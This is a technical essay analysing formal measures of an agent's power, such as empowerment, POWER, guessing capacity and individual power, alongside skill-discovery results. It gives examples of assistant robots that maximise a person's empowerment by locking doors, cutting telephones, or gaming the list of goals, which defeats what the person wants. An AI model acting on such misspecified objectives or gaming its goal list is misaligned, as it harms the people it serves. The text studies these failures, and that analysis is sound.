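Oberman finds that empowerment meets the first two requirements and satisfies the data-processing inequality "by construction". It fails the fourth, because a loss in bits doesn't measure how much less the person can get of what they want. He uses empowerment only as a sanity check.

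POWER fails the first two in his comparison. It needs a distribution of rewards, which critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney consider the weak point of the power-seeking theorems. It also fails to separate control from luck, since a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER. This second problem depends on the distribution. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state without a choice has the same POWER, the average reward, whatever happens there. Luck still affects POWER through the coin toss, which lowers it without reducing the agent's control over whether it gets X or Y.

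The first requirement concerns rewards only, and empowerment still needs a sensor and a horizon.

Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as two ways of turning a more basic comparison into a number. In that comparison, state *x* is at least as powerful as *x′* if the agent can do at least as well from *x* under every possible utility function. He notes that this leaves many pairs of states unranked, such as being rich but housebound and being poor but mobile, because each has an advantage that the other lacks.

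Taken literally, the order never ranks two different states of the same world, because a utility function that rewards only being at *x′* rewards an agent there immediately, while an agent at *x* can get the reward only later, after discounting. This doesn't affect Oberman's theorems, which compare the same state at different levels of reliance. To compare different states, we can leave out the starting state, as POWER does. Then *x* ranks at least as high as *x′* when an agent at *x* can imitate everything an agent at *x′* can do next. For such pairs, POWER also ranks *x* at least as high under every reward distribution, and so do empowerment and the reachable count. The measures can disagree only about pairs where each agent can do something the other can't.

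Oberman's own index of loss uses the value the person can guarantee under their original utility function, whatever the adviser says. If the person is indifferent between X₁ and X₂, or between X and X′, neither the coin toss nor the extra copy changes this value. It is the only measure here that is the same in every row of the table, but it requires knowing what the person wants.

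## Whether these properties single out empowerment

The comparison with other measures suggests an argument that empowerment is the most representation-robust measure of power:

1. A measure of power should not depend on what people call the actions, states and readings.
2. It should not rise when someone merges readings and so erases the distinctions between them.
3. Empowerment meets both conditions.
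4. Rival measures don't.
5. So empowerment is the most representation-robust measure.

The first premise is hard to dispute, provided the new names don't give the agent information it lacked. The second is plausible because merging readings gives the agent nothing new to do. The third holds only if the modeller uses the closed-loop version when action names vary from place to place, and ties the noise level to a fixed scale when readings are continuous.

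The fourth premise is the weak one. POWER with fresh uniform rewards fails the second condition, but the count of reachable readings meets both conditions as stated. To exclude the count, a defender of the argument has to extend the second condition from mergers to all garblings, including noisy ones, which can raise the count. The extension is reasonable, since noise gives an agent no more control than merging does. Empowerment meets the stronger condition, but so do many other measures.

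### Blackwell's order

In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared channels by how useful they are to a decision-maker. The decision-maker sees the reading but not the action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and the decision. For example, someone might see a lamp and win a prize for naming the button another person pressed.

One channel is below another in Blackwell's order if garbling the other's output can produce it. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when the first channel is no better than the second in any decision problem, whatever the payoffs and however often each action occurs. As Rauh and colleagues explain, one direction is easy, because someone with the second channel can garble its output and then decide as they would have with the first. It is harder to prove the converse, that if no garbling of the second channel yields the first, then the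 first is strictly better in some decision problem. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, calls this order arguably the most natural way to define "less informative".

The order is partial, so some pairs of channels are unranked. A measure respects the order if it never gives a lower channel a higher score. Any such measure has the properties the argument requires for readings, because merging readings is a garbling and renaming them is a garbling that another garbling can undo.

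Buscemi remarks that essentially any meaningful measure of information should satisfy a data-processing inequality. He also proves that one channel is a garbling of another if, for every set of messages and every way of encoding them as actions, someone who sees the other channel's reading can guess the message at least as well as someone who sees the first's. The corresponding statement for mutual information is false. Guessing is therefore more closely connected to garbling than mutual information is, and it also provides an alternative to empowerment.

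### A rival that also passes

For each reading, take the largest probability that any action gives it, add these up, and take the logarithm:

$$G=\log_2\sum_s\max_a p(s\mid a).$$

We call this the guessing capacity. If the agent presses one of *k* buttons at random, someone who hasn't seen the reading guesses the button correctly with probability 1/*k*. Someone who has seen it names the button most likely to have produced it, and is right with probability 1/*k* times the sum in the formula. Seeing the reading therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2*ᴳ*.

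Computer security researchers use the same quantity to measure how much a system leaks about a secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that 2*ᴳ* limits the improvement in guessing any hidden quantity that affects the reading only through the input. The limit also holds if the observer gets several guesses or wants to maximise some other payoff. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes this measure as the most robust estimate of leakage, because it is the largest leakage over all payoffs and all input probabilities. The literature therefore already describes a different capacity as the most robust, though in a different sense of the word.

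The guessing capacity respects Blackwell's order. If a garbling turns reading *s* into reading *t* with probability φ(*t*|*s*), then

$$\sum_t\max_a\sum_s\varphi(t\mid s)\,p(s\mid a)\;\le\;\sum_t\sum_s\varphi(t\mid s)\max_a p(s\mid a)=\sum_s\max_a p(s\mid a).$$

The inequality holds because choosing the best action separately for each *s* does at least as well as choosing one action for every *s*. The equality holds because the probabilities φ(*t*|*s*) add up to 1 for each *s*. Renaming actions also leaves the value unchanged, since the formula takes a maximum over all actions.

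In a deterministic world, guessing capacity and empowerment both equal the logarithm of the number of reachable readings. They are also equal when a coin toss splits an outcome, when someone copies a button, and on the ring of four noisy buttons, where both are 1 bit. They differ after some mergers of the ring's readings. Merging one opposite pair reduces empowerment to 0.5 bits and merging three readings reduces it to 0.32 bits, but the guessing capacity is 0.585 bits in both cases.

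They can also rank two situations in opposite orders. Suppose one machine has two buttons and two readings, and gives the wrong reading 11% of the time. A second machine gives the right reading 55% of the time and a blank the other 45%.

| Machine | Empowerment (bits) | Guessing capacity (bits) | Chance of guessing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading 11% of the time | 0.500 | log₂(0.89 + 0.89) = 0.832 | 89% |
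| Blank 45% of the time | 0.550 | log₂(0.55 + 0.55 + 0.45) = 0.632 | 77.5% |

The machine with blanks has higher empowerment but lower guessing capacity than the error-prone machine. Both measures respect Blackwell's order, so they can disagree only if the order leaves the two machines unranked, meaning that neither can be obtained by garbling the other. Garbling the readings of the machine with blanks can't produce the error-prone machine, because garbling can't raise the chance of a correct guess from 77.5% to 89%. Garbling the error-prone machine can't produce the machine with blanks either, because every reading would still be possible from either button, while the machine with blanks has readings that can come from only one.

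Additivity might also favour empowerment. It requires that if an agent has two machines that don't affect each other, its total is the sum of the two scores. This excludes some measures that respect the order. One such measure is the logarithm of the number of results an agent can guarantee, meaning the size of the largest set of actions whose readings never overlap. On a ring of five noisy buttons, that number is two. With two such rings, the agent can use the pairs (1,1), (2,3), (3,5), (4,2) and (5,4), whose readings never overlap, so the number is five rather than the four that additivity requires.

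Additivity doesn't exclude the guessing capacity. For independent machines, the largest probability of a pair of readings is the product of the separate largest probabilities, so the sums over readings multiply and their logarithms add.

Other measures also meet these conditions. Issa and colleagues show that the guessing capacity is the infinite-order case of a family of measures called Sibson mutual information, maximised over the input. Shannon's capacity is the order-one case. Every order in between also respects garbling and adds up over independent parts. At order two, the error-prone machine scores 0.69 bits and the machine with blanks 0.59. The ranking switches at an order of about 1.25. So the argument's conditions, even with additivity added, leave a continuous range of measures that don't all rank the same machine as giving more control.

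### One use or many

Only Shannon's capacity can be read as a rate of nearly error-free transmission over many uses. Over a thousand presses, the guessing capacities of the machines with blanks and with errors are 632 and 832 bits respectively, but an agent could not reliably send that many. Someone who tries to guess all thousand presses of the error-prone machine succeeds with probability 0.89¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁶⁸. This is 2⁸³² times better than guessing blind, but success is still extremely unlikely. In Issa and colleagues' terms, Shannon capacity measures the improvement in guessing only for functions of the input that an observer can reconstruct reliably.

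An agent therefore has a good reason to use empowerment if it faces the same situation many times, with independent errors, and can spread one large choice over many presses. A pilot who makes thousands of small corrections comes closer to this than a person who signs a contract. An agent that acts once from each state can't spread its choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the coding interpretation of capacity applies in the limit of repeated uses, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) uses this to justify a different measure when an observer receives only one output.

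The guessing capacity does have a meaning for an agent that acts once. Let *M* be the sum in its formula, and let a fixed lottery give each reading *s* with probability *q(s)* = maxₐ *p(s|a)*/*M*. Then *p(s|a)* ≤ *M q(s)* for every action *a*. So for any goal that attaches non-negative payoffs to the readings, an agent that picks its action to suit the goal gets on average at most *M* times the lottery's average payoff. For the error-prone machine the lottery is a fair coin. If someone names one of the two readings at random, the coin produces it half the time and the agent 89% of the time, which is 1.78 times as often.

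This meaning has a drawback, however, because guessing capacity can be high even when actions rarely work. Suppose a panel has a thousand buttons, each of which produces its own result 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Then *M* = 1000 × 0.01 + 0.99 = 10.99, and the guessing capacity is 3.46 bits, compared with 1 bit for a switch that always works. The panel's empowerment is only 0.01 × log₂ 1000 ≈ 0.1 bits.

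In security, the higher figure is the sensible one. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by Smith that compares two leaks of a 64-bit secret. One reveals the whole secret for one in eight of its possible values, and the other always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first leak and 9 for the second, yet a thief can guess the secret with probability at least 1/8 after the first leak and only 2⁻⁵⁵ after the second. A thief needs to succeed only once, but a person who wants one particular result from the panel will fail to get it 99 times out of 100. I would not call the panel's owner more powerful than the switch's owner, so empowerment is the better measure for this pair.

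The guessing capacity has already appeared in the literature on power, as a special case of the individual power defined by Heitzig and Potham. The two are equal when the exponent ζ is 1, each final outcome is a goal, there is no discount and the person always picks the best action. Heitzig and Potham's proof that this score is never below empowerment therefore matches Issa and colleagues' proof that mutual information never exceeds leakage.

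With Heitzig and Potham's recommended ζ = 2, the panel's score is log₂(1000 × 0.01² + 0.99²) ≈ 0.11 bits, close to its empowerment. But when each outcome is a goal, the score respects Blackwell's order only if ζ = 1. Splitting an outcome at random raises the score if ζ < 1, and merging the halves raises it if ζ > 1, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Anyone who accepts Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom must therefore either translate the goals or give up the second premise.

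### When merging actions makes a channel more useful

Blackwell's order compares channels with the same actions, so it guarantees nothing about merging or renaming actions. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which merging inputs makes a channel more useful for a particular decision. Their example amounts to a lamp with three buttons, A, B and C. In the merged version, the lamp no longer registers whether someone pressed A or B, and responds as if the press were A or B with equal probability.

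| Button pressed | How often | Lamp lights, original machine | Lamp lights, A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | never | 1/3 of the time |
| B | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| C | 1/4 | always | always |

An observer sees the lamp and names a button. They score a point for correctly naming B or C, and nothing when the button was A. With the original machine, they do best by naming B when the lamp is dark, and they average 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. With the merged machine, they name B when the lamp is dark and C when it is lit, and average 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

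The original machine gives more information about the buttons overall, but much of it is about A, which is worth nothing. In the merged machine, the lamp stays dark after B two thirds of the time instead of one third, so the observer recognises B more often. Since the merged channel is better for one decision, it can't be a garbling of the original.

It is still what Rauh and colleagues call "less capable", meaning that its mutual information is no higher than the original channel's for any input probabilities. They prove that this holds whenever a channel's inputs are merged in this way. The capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the guessing capacity from 1 bit to 0.74. The pair of machines with errors and blanks also shows that a channel can transmit less information and still be more useful, this time without any merging. The machine with blanks is more capable, because it transmits 55%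 of the entropy of the button choice and the machine with errors never transmits more than about 50%. Yet the machine with errors is better for guessing the button.

The example matters for the robustness argument because a score taken from one fixed decision problem respects Blackwell's order and still rises here when actions merge. To prevent this, a modeller needs a wider order, which Shannon introduced. Nasser (2017) describes it in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*. One channel contains another if the second can be simulated from the first by randomising at the input and the output, with randomness that sender and receiver share. Blackwell's order is the special case with randomisation only at the output. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) derives a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem for the wider order.

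A measure that respects Shannon's order doesn't change when actions or readings are renamed, and it can't rise when they are merged with fixed weights. Empowerment respects this order because processing a channel's inputs or outputs can't raise its capacity and, by convexity, neither can mixing several channels produced by such processing. Guessing capacity respects the order for the same reasons, so this stronger requirement still doesn't distinguish the two measures.

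### An order first, then a number

Blackwell's theorem concerns a decision-maker who reads a channel's output, whereas empowerment concerns an agent who chooses its input. When two states are compared under one sensor, the relevant special case of Shannon's order is therefore randomisation at the input alone, which Nasser calls input-degradedness. He proves that channel A can imitate channel B in this way exactly when every row of B is a weighted average of the rows of A. This is the condition under which no merger of sensor readings could reverse the ranking of the two states.

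Oberman's comparison of states under every possible utility function extends the same idea to whole futures. It ranks one state at least as high as another exactly when the set of futures an agent can bring about from the first contains the other's set. This order is the first layer of his account of power, and the second is any rule that turns these sets into numbers without reversing the order, as POWER and empowerment do. Such a rule also ranks the pairs that the order leaves unranked, but Oberman observes that this requires an additional input, such as a utility function.

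He says that all such numbers agree on the pairs the first layer ranks. None of them can reverse a ranking, but some give both agents in a ranked pair the same value. For example, suppose one agent has all four buttons of the noisy ring and another has only buttons 1 and 3. The first agent can imitate the second, and by pressing button 2 it can also guarantee a reading of 2 or 3, which the second achieves only half the time. Empowerment and the guessing capacity are 1 bit for both agents. POWER with independent uniform rewards is higher for the agent with four buttons, because readings 2 and 3 sometimes carry the best rewards. POWER fails the argument's second condition, but on this pair it reflects a difference in control that the two capacities don't.

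POWER requires a distribution of rewards as an additional input. The capacities don't, so Oberman's requirement that a measure work without one doesn't distinguish between them. The capacities instead require a convention for what a noisy choice is worth. Empowerment values it by how much the agent could transmit reliably over many uses of the channel, and the guessing capacity by how much one use improves the odds of guessing correctly. The ranking of the machine with errors and the machine with blanks depends entirely on that convention.

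## What a measure blind to names leaves out

Empowerment depends only on which results the agent can tell apart, so it doesn't change when someone renames actions or readings, and it doesn't measure which results anyone wants, how far apart they are, or whether a control does what its user expects. These omissions may not matter to someone who only wants to know how much an agent can influence, but they matter to a designer building a machine to increase a person's empowerment, because the machine will treat every distinguishable result as equally worth having.

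### Four rooms and seven toggles

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go wrong. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to be in one of them. The hub also has a board of seven toggles that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a toggle or wait. After entering a room, the person stays there. A robot chooses whether the toggles move and the doors stay locked, or the doors open and the toggles are stuck.

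If the toggles work, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step, which are seven flips and doing nothing. Trying a locked door has the same result as doing nothing. The sensor shows the whole state at every step, so all 8³ = 512 sequences produce different readings and the person's empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore lock the doors, and the person can't reach the room they want, whichever room that is.

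Over *T* steps, *m* toggles give *T* log₂(*m* + 1) bits, while *N* doors give log₂(*NT* + 1), so the gap grows without limit as toggles are added. In the example, two toggles are enough to exceed the doors, with 4.75 bits against 3.70. The toggles also give more bits if the sensor shows only the final state. The person can then leave any set of up to three toggles flipped, which makes 64 patterns, or 6 bits. With the doors working, there are five final locations, or 2.32 bits.

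The paper also calculates goal revelation, its term for how much an observer learns from the resulting history about which goal the person was pursuing, when every goal is equally likely. This is 2 bits when the doors work, the maximum for four goals. It is 0 when the toggles work, because the person tries a locked door whatever their goal and nothing happens. The person could use the toggles to signal a goal, but this would still convey at most 2 bits.

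### Swapping the results

An observer may be able to tell what a person wants even if the person never gets it. Suppose a person using an interface has one of two goals, X or Y, and attains it 90% of the time. Otherwise, the interface fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The observer learns nothing about the goal from a failure and can identify it with certainty from any other result, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

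Now suppose someone rewires the interface to swap the results of pursuing X and pursuing Y. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because the observer can now infer from Y that the person wanted X, but the person's success rate has fallen from 90% to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation stays the same under any permutation of equally likely goals. Their proof is the same as the one for relabeling a channel's inputs, with goals as the inputs.

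The theorem concerns information about goals, and it doesn't always carry over to empowerment. It covers only what happens when the person pursues each goal in their usual way, while empowerment also depends on the other actions they could take. Suppose the interface also has a third button that always gives Z, which the person never wants. The capacity is then log₂(2^0.9 + 1) ≈ 1.52 bits. If the rewiring also disconnects this button, the capacity falls to 0.9 bits, but goal revelation doesn't change.

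The result does carry over if the rewiring only permutes the controls, because that is a relabeling of actions. Empowerment stays at 0.9 bits, even if the goals are not equally likely. If the two buttons swap at random before every press and the person can't tell, the swap works like the hidden coin and empowerment falls to 0 bits. Empowerment therefore drops when the interface becomes unpredictable, but not when it is consistently wrong.

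According to the paper, Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the text and carried out the derivations under an author's direction, and other model instances checked the mathematics. The authors take responsibility for the result. Readers can check both examples by counting.

### How often the scores disagree

The building and the swapped interface were designed to separate the measures. To compare them in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state a person has eight actions and five possible outcomes. The simulation draws each action's outcome probabilities uniformly from all distributions over the five outcomes. The person wants one of the outcomes and takes the action most likely to produce it.

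On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When the measures disagreed, the state with the most goal revelation usually still ranked high for empowerment. Its average rank was the 98.3rd percentile.

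The overall rankings were similar too. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.75, so the two measures ranked about seven in eight pairs of states in the same order. In a smaller set of runs, agreement fell as the environments grew, from a τ of 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

The simulation also includes a third score, a lower bound on goal revelation that rises with the individual power defined by Heitzig and Potham. Individual power equals the guessing capacity under the simulation's conditions, so the simulation also shows how often Shannon's capacity and the guessing capacity rank randomly drawn states differently. The average τ between the two capacities was 0.58, which means that they ranked roughly one pair of states in five in opposite orders.

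As the authors point out, these figures come from conditions that favour agreement. Every outcome is something the person might want, so there are no useless toggles, and no one has rewired the controls. The 57.8% doesn't indicate how often an empowerment-maximising assistant would choose well in a real building, where most of what a person can change is irrelevant to their goals.

### Skills that barely move

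Researchers who train robots without task rewards encountered the same invariance years earlier. In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent draws a skill at random and acts on it. A second network predicts the skill from the resulting states, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is good. This maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. *Variational Intrinsic Control* took this approach in 2016. Two widely used successors are DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2019) and DADS ("Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills", 2020).

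Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, including one that shrinks every movement to a millimetre. *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) argued that maximizing it therefore has infinitely many optimal solutions, and that training finds the easiest. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, DIAYN learned to hold different postures without going anywhere. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the skills from DIAYN and DADS changed the robot's state less than random actions did. On a task that required jumping over hurdles, both methods did worse after 2 million training episodes than after 500,000.

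If an agent draws from sixteen skills with equal probability, the states can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about which one it drew. Sixteen recognisable postures already reach this limit, so learning to walk adds nothing. Empowerment has no such limit, because it is the maximum over everything the agent could do. An agent that can hold any of sixteen postures in any of sixteen places has 8 bits of empowerment. Empowerment therefore increases with the number of places the agent can reach, but it is the same 4 bits for sixteen distant places as for sixteen slightly different bends of the knee.

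Park and colleagues replaced mutual information with an objective that depends on distance. Their method, LSD, represents each skill by a vector *z* and learns a map φ from states to vectors. It trains the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\cdot z\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|\ \text{for all states } x,y,$$

where *s₀* and *s_T* are the first and last states. To score well, the agent has to move a long way through φ's space in the direction of *z*. The constraint prevents φ from exaggerating distances, so the agent must also move a long way in the original state space. Ant then learned to travel far in almost every direction.

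They also tested the methods on a point that moves around a plane and has to reach random goals with no further training. With goals up to 10 units away along each axis, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN reached 41%. With goals up to 80 units away, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. A version of DIAYN that always started from the same place in training, and whose policy didn't receive the point's position as input, reached 100% of the near goals and 15% of the far ones. This test is weaker evidence about the invariance than the Ant results, because a point has no posture to vary. The paper attributes DIAYN's difficulty mainly to its tying each skill to a fixed position, which makes unfamiliar goals hard to reach.

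Distance, like added noise, depends on the units. The 2022 experiments rescaled every quantity on the locomotion robots by how much it varied under random behaviour, which is a reasonable convention but not the only possible one.

Rescaling didn't lead the method to learn the right skills. With a robot arm, LSD learned to cover a lot of distance by waving the gripper without ever touching the object on the table. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures distance by difficulty. Its method, CSD, trains a model to predict the next state under the agent's current skills and treats unlikely transitions as long ones. Once the agent can do something reliably, repeating it earns little reward, so the agent turns to something harder.

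In a simulated kitchen, the researchers trained each method to find sixteen skills without any task reward, then checked which of thirteen tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, the skills completed at least once in fifty attempts. CSD completed ten on average, DIAYN four, LSD two and DADS none. CSD first learned to control the sliding cabinet. The distance it assigned to moving the cabinet then fell, and the agent moved on to other objects.

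A change of units doesn't affect CSD's distance. The model predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the next state *s′*, and the distance is (*s′* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*s′* − μ). Converting radians to degrees changes the covariance along with the states, and the two changes cancel. So a measure can capture more than distinguishability without depending on the modeller's units. But difficulty of control doesn't measure value either, since a method that favours hard-to-control objects would favour a stiff, useless toggle as much as the kettle.

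In *METRA* (2023), Park, Rybkin and Levine measured distance by time. Their method limits how far φ can move in one step, so two states are far apart if the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. This distance doesn't depend on the names or coordinates of the states, only on which states can follow which. The problem with mutual information therefore comes from ignoring how the states connect, which renaming doesn't alter, rather than from ignoring their names.

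Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, questioned whether METRA had abandoned mutual information. They pointed out that its training procedure enforces the one-step limit only on average, not for every pair of neighbouring states. Learning φ then approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. The agent's reward is another such bound plus an exploration bonus. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features, keeps both parts and performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks.

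This supports using the mutual information between skills and states as part of a practical method, but not as a complete objective, because the methods that get robots moving still add something to it. Zheng and colleagues identify a term in the usual reward that discourages exploration, and report that removing it lets the skills cover more of the state space. In their ablation experiments, performance also depended on the form they chose for the learned representation.

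### Task-independence and its limits

A defender can answer that empowerment is designed to ignore what people want. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a task-independent measure, and one of Oberman's requirements is that a measure likewise ignore how good the outcomes are. Salge and colleagues hypothesised that seeking empowerment would nevertheless help with a range of goals.

Ji and colleagues prove part of this hypothesis for worlds with finitely many states. They give each state an independent random reward with mean zero, scaled so that the reward of an agent that visited all states equally often would have a standard deviation of 1. The agent then picks the skill that suits the rewards best. The average reward from that skill is at least 0.34 for each bit of mutual information between the agent's skills and its future state. In one of their grid worlds, an agent that sought empowerment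 picked up a key to locked areas without having been told to value it, and carried it to the middle of the map, where it could reach the most places.

The bound guarantees a minimum but doesn't rank states. Suppose one state has two buttons that always produce their own outcomes, and another has three buttons that each produce their own outcome 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66 bits. But if the outcomes have independent normal rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an agent that knows the rewards before choosing can expect 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second, because the wider choice makes up for the errors.

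The bound also assumes that no state is more likely than another to be rewarding. Ji and colleagues prove that if the rewards favour certain states, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt to the rewards. The building is an example, because only the rooms matter to the person but the bits of empowerment come from the toggles.

### Relearning the controls

The second defence applies to the swapped interface, where the user can press the other button. Empowerment measures the user's best way of using the interface, so the swapped version should get full marks. The success rate of 0 holds only if the user never adapts.

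This defence depends on what the user knows. Suppose two buttons work perfectly, but the user thinks it equally likely that someone has or hasn't swapped them. Empowerment for a single press is then 0 bits, as in the hidden-coin problem. With two presses, the user can relearn which button does what from the first and choose the result of the second, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

With 26 shuffled keys that each type a different letter, a user who remembers each result needs at most 25 presses to learn the arrangement. That is easy on a keyboard, where mistakes are harmless. But if one of the buttons starts a fire, the user can't safely experiment, and a measure that assumes they already know the arrangement overstates their control.

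A user who wrongly believes that nothing has changed is worse off than one who knows they are unsure what each button does. The first user presses X, gets Y, and may blame themselves or the machine before suspecting that the buttons were swapped. Standard empowerment doesn't capture this mistake because the channel table doesn't include the agent's beliefs about the buttons.

According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed in 2022 that permuting the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change the one-step information from the user's commands to the next state. Their remedy adds a second term to the objective, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command. They assume that people issue noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, even while adapting to it, so an interface that people can use consistently scores higher than one that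 confuses them. The remedy fails if users respond to a bad mapping with commands that are wrong but consistent.

The defence is strongest when the agent being scored also chooses its own labels. In skill discovery, it makes no difference whether a robot calls walking north "skill 3" or "skill 7", because nobody expects skill 3 to be a particular behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call relabeling a symmetry in this setting. Ignoring the labels becomes a failure when they stand for another agent's goals, as they do for an assistant.

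### Choosing the sensor to fit the purpose

The third defence is that the choice of sensor can make empowerment reflect what matters. The locked doors are a problem only because the sensor reports the toggles. If it reports only where the person is, flipping a toggle doesn't change the reading, and the robot should open the doors. The table gives the person's empowerment in the building under four sensors.

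| What the sensor shows | Toggles work, doors locked (bits) | Doors work, toggles stuck (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every state along the way | 9 | 3.70 |
| Final state | 6 | 2.32 |
| Final location only | 0 | 2.32 |
| Final toggle positions only | 6 | 0 |

The last two sensors are both coarser versions of the second, and both are consistent with the data-processing inequality. One leads the robot to open the doors and the other to lock them. Channel theory gives no reason to prefer either sensor, so the choice depends on knowing that the person wants to be in a room.

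Skill-discovery researchers have made this kind of choice for years, and their experiments show what is lost. In the 2022 study, when DIAYN's second network received only the robot's position on the ground, the robot learned to move around. But the study notes that someone has to specify which dimensions matter, and that the robot neglects everything else. Without such a restriction, the study's own method found sixteen skills for Ant: five for travelling, six for rotating, three for posing and two for flipping. If the eleven non-travelling skills end roughly where they started, a position sensor can distinguish only six results, and the value of the set would fall from 4 bits to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

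On the robot-arm tasks, the 2023 study calls the equivalent restriction an "oracle" prior, which shows the network only the coordinates of the object on the table. Without it, the older methods mostly failed to learn to manipulate the object. Park and colleagues found that CSD without the oracle did about as well as the best of the older methods with it. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather not choose the sensor by hand, but it also shows how much the older methods had relied on the oracle.

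Leaving something out of the sensor has more serious consequences when an assistant maximises the score. Suppose each room in the building also has a telephone. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment over location has no reason to keep the telephones connected, because cutting them off wouldn't lower the score. Whoever chooses the sensor therefore decides which of the person's abilities count as power and which the robot can remove without penalty.

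Choosing a better sensor doesn't help with the swapped interface, because a sensor specifies which results count but not which result belongs to which intention. Permuting the four doors, so that each leads to a different room from the one on its sign, leaves the person's empowerment over location at 2.32 bits. Empowerment is also unchanged for every other sensor in the table, because the proof of invariance under relabeling applies to any sensor.

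### Starting from goals

Heitzig and Potham's individual power includes that connection, because it scores how likely the person is to attain each goal on a list. Under the swapped interface, a person who keeps pressing the old buttons attains neither goal, so the score falls. If the person adapts, both probabilities return to 90%. The measure therefore requires the robot's model of how people behave as an input. Empowerment needs no such model, because it assumes the best possible use of the controls.

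Heitzig and Potham derive much of their formula from axioms. Six of these concern the probability of attaining a single goal, discounted for delay. They require, for example, that this discounted probability be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it depend only on what the person's and the robot's behaviour makes likely to happen. More than one formula satisfies the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

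Seven more axioms govern how to combine the goals into one number. Adding an unreachable goal must not change the result. Discounting all goals equally must not change how two situations rank, and the power from two independent situations must add up. Together with the preference for reliability, the axioms determine the formula for individual power, apart from a constant factor and the value of ζ.

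One of the seven, neutrality, makes this measure independent of names as well. The score depends only on how many goals have each probability of success, not on which goals they are. Entering a room and flipping a toggle count equally if both are on the list. If the goals are the five locations and there is no discount, the person in the building scores 0 bits with the toggles working and 2.32 bits with the doors working. If every complete state is a separate goal, the scores are 6 and 2.32 bits. These match the scores from the location sensor and the final-state sensor, respectively. In a deterministic world with goals that don't overlap, choosing the list of goals is equivalent to choosing a sensor.

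The axioms require only that every state belong to at least one goal on the list, and both lists satisfy this. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to guess what a particular person wants, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. They suggest deriving a broad list of possible goals from how large language models represent states of the world and human goals in general. This would mostly require statistical data instead of information about individuals, and they expect it to reduce the risk from getting one person's goals wrong. They also describe an alternative that avoids choosing the list separately.

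A list built from population statistics would probably include rooms and telephones and leave out most arrangements of toggles. It might also leave out what matters only to a few people, and the score would then give the robot no reason to protect it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of goals, a problem they take up in a separate manuscript.
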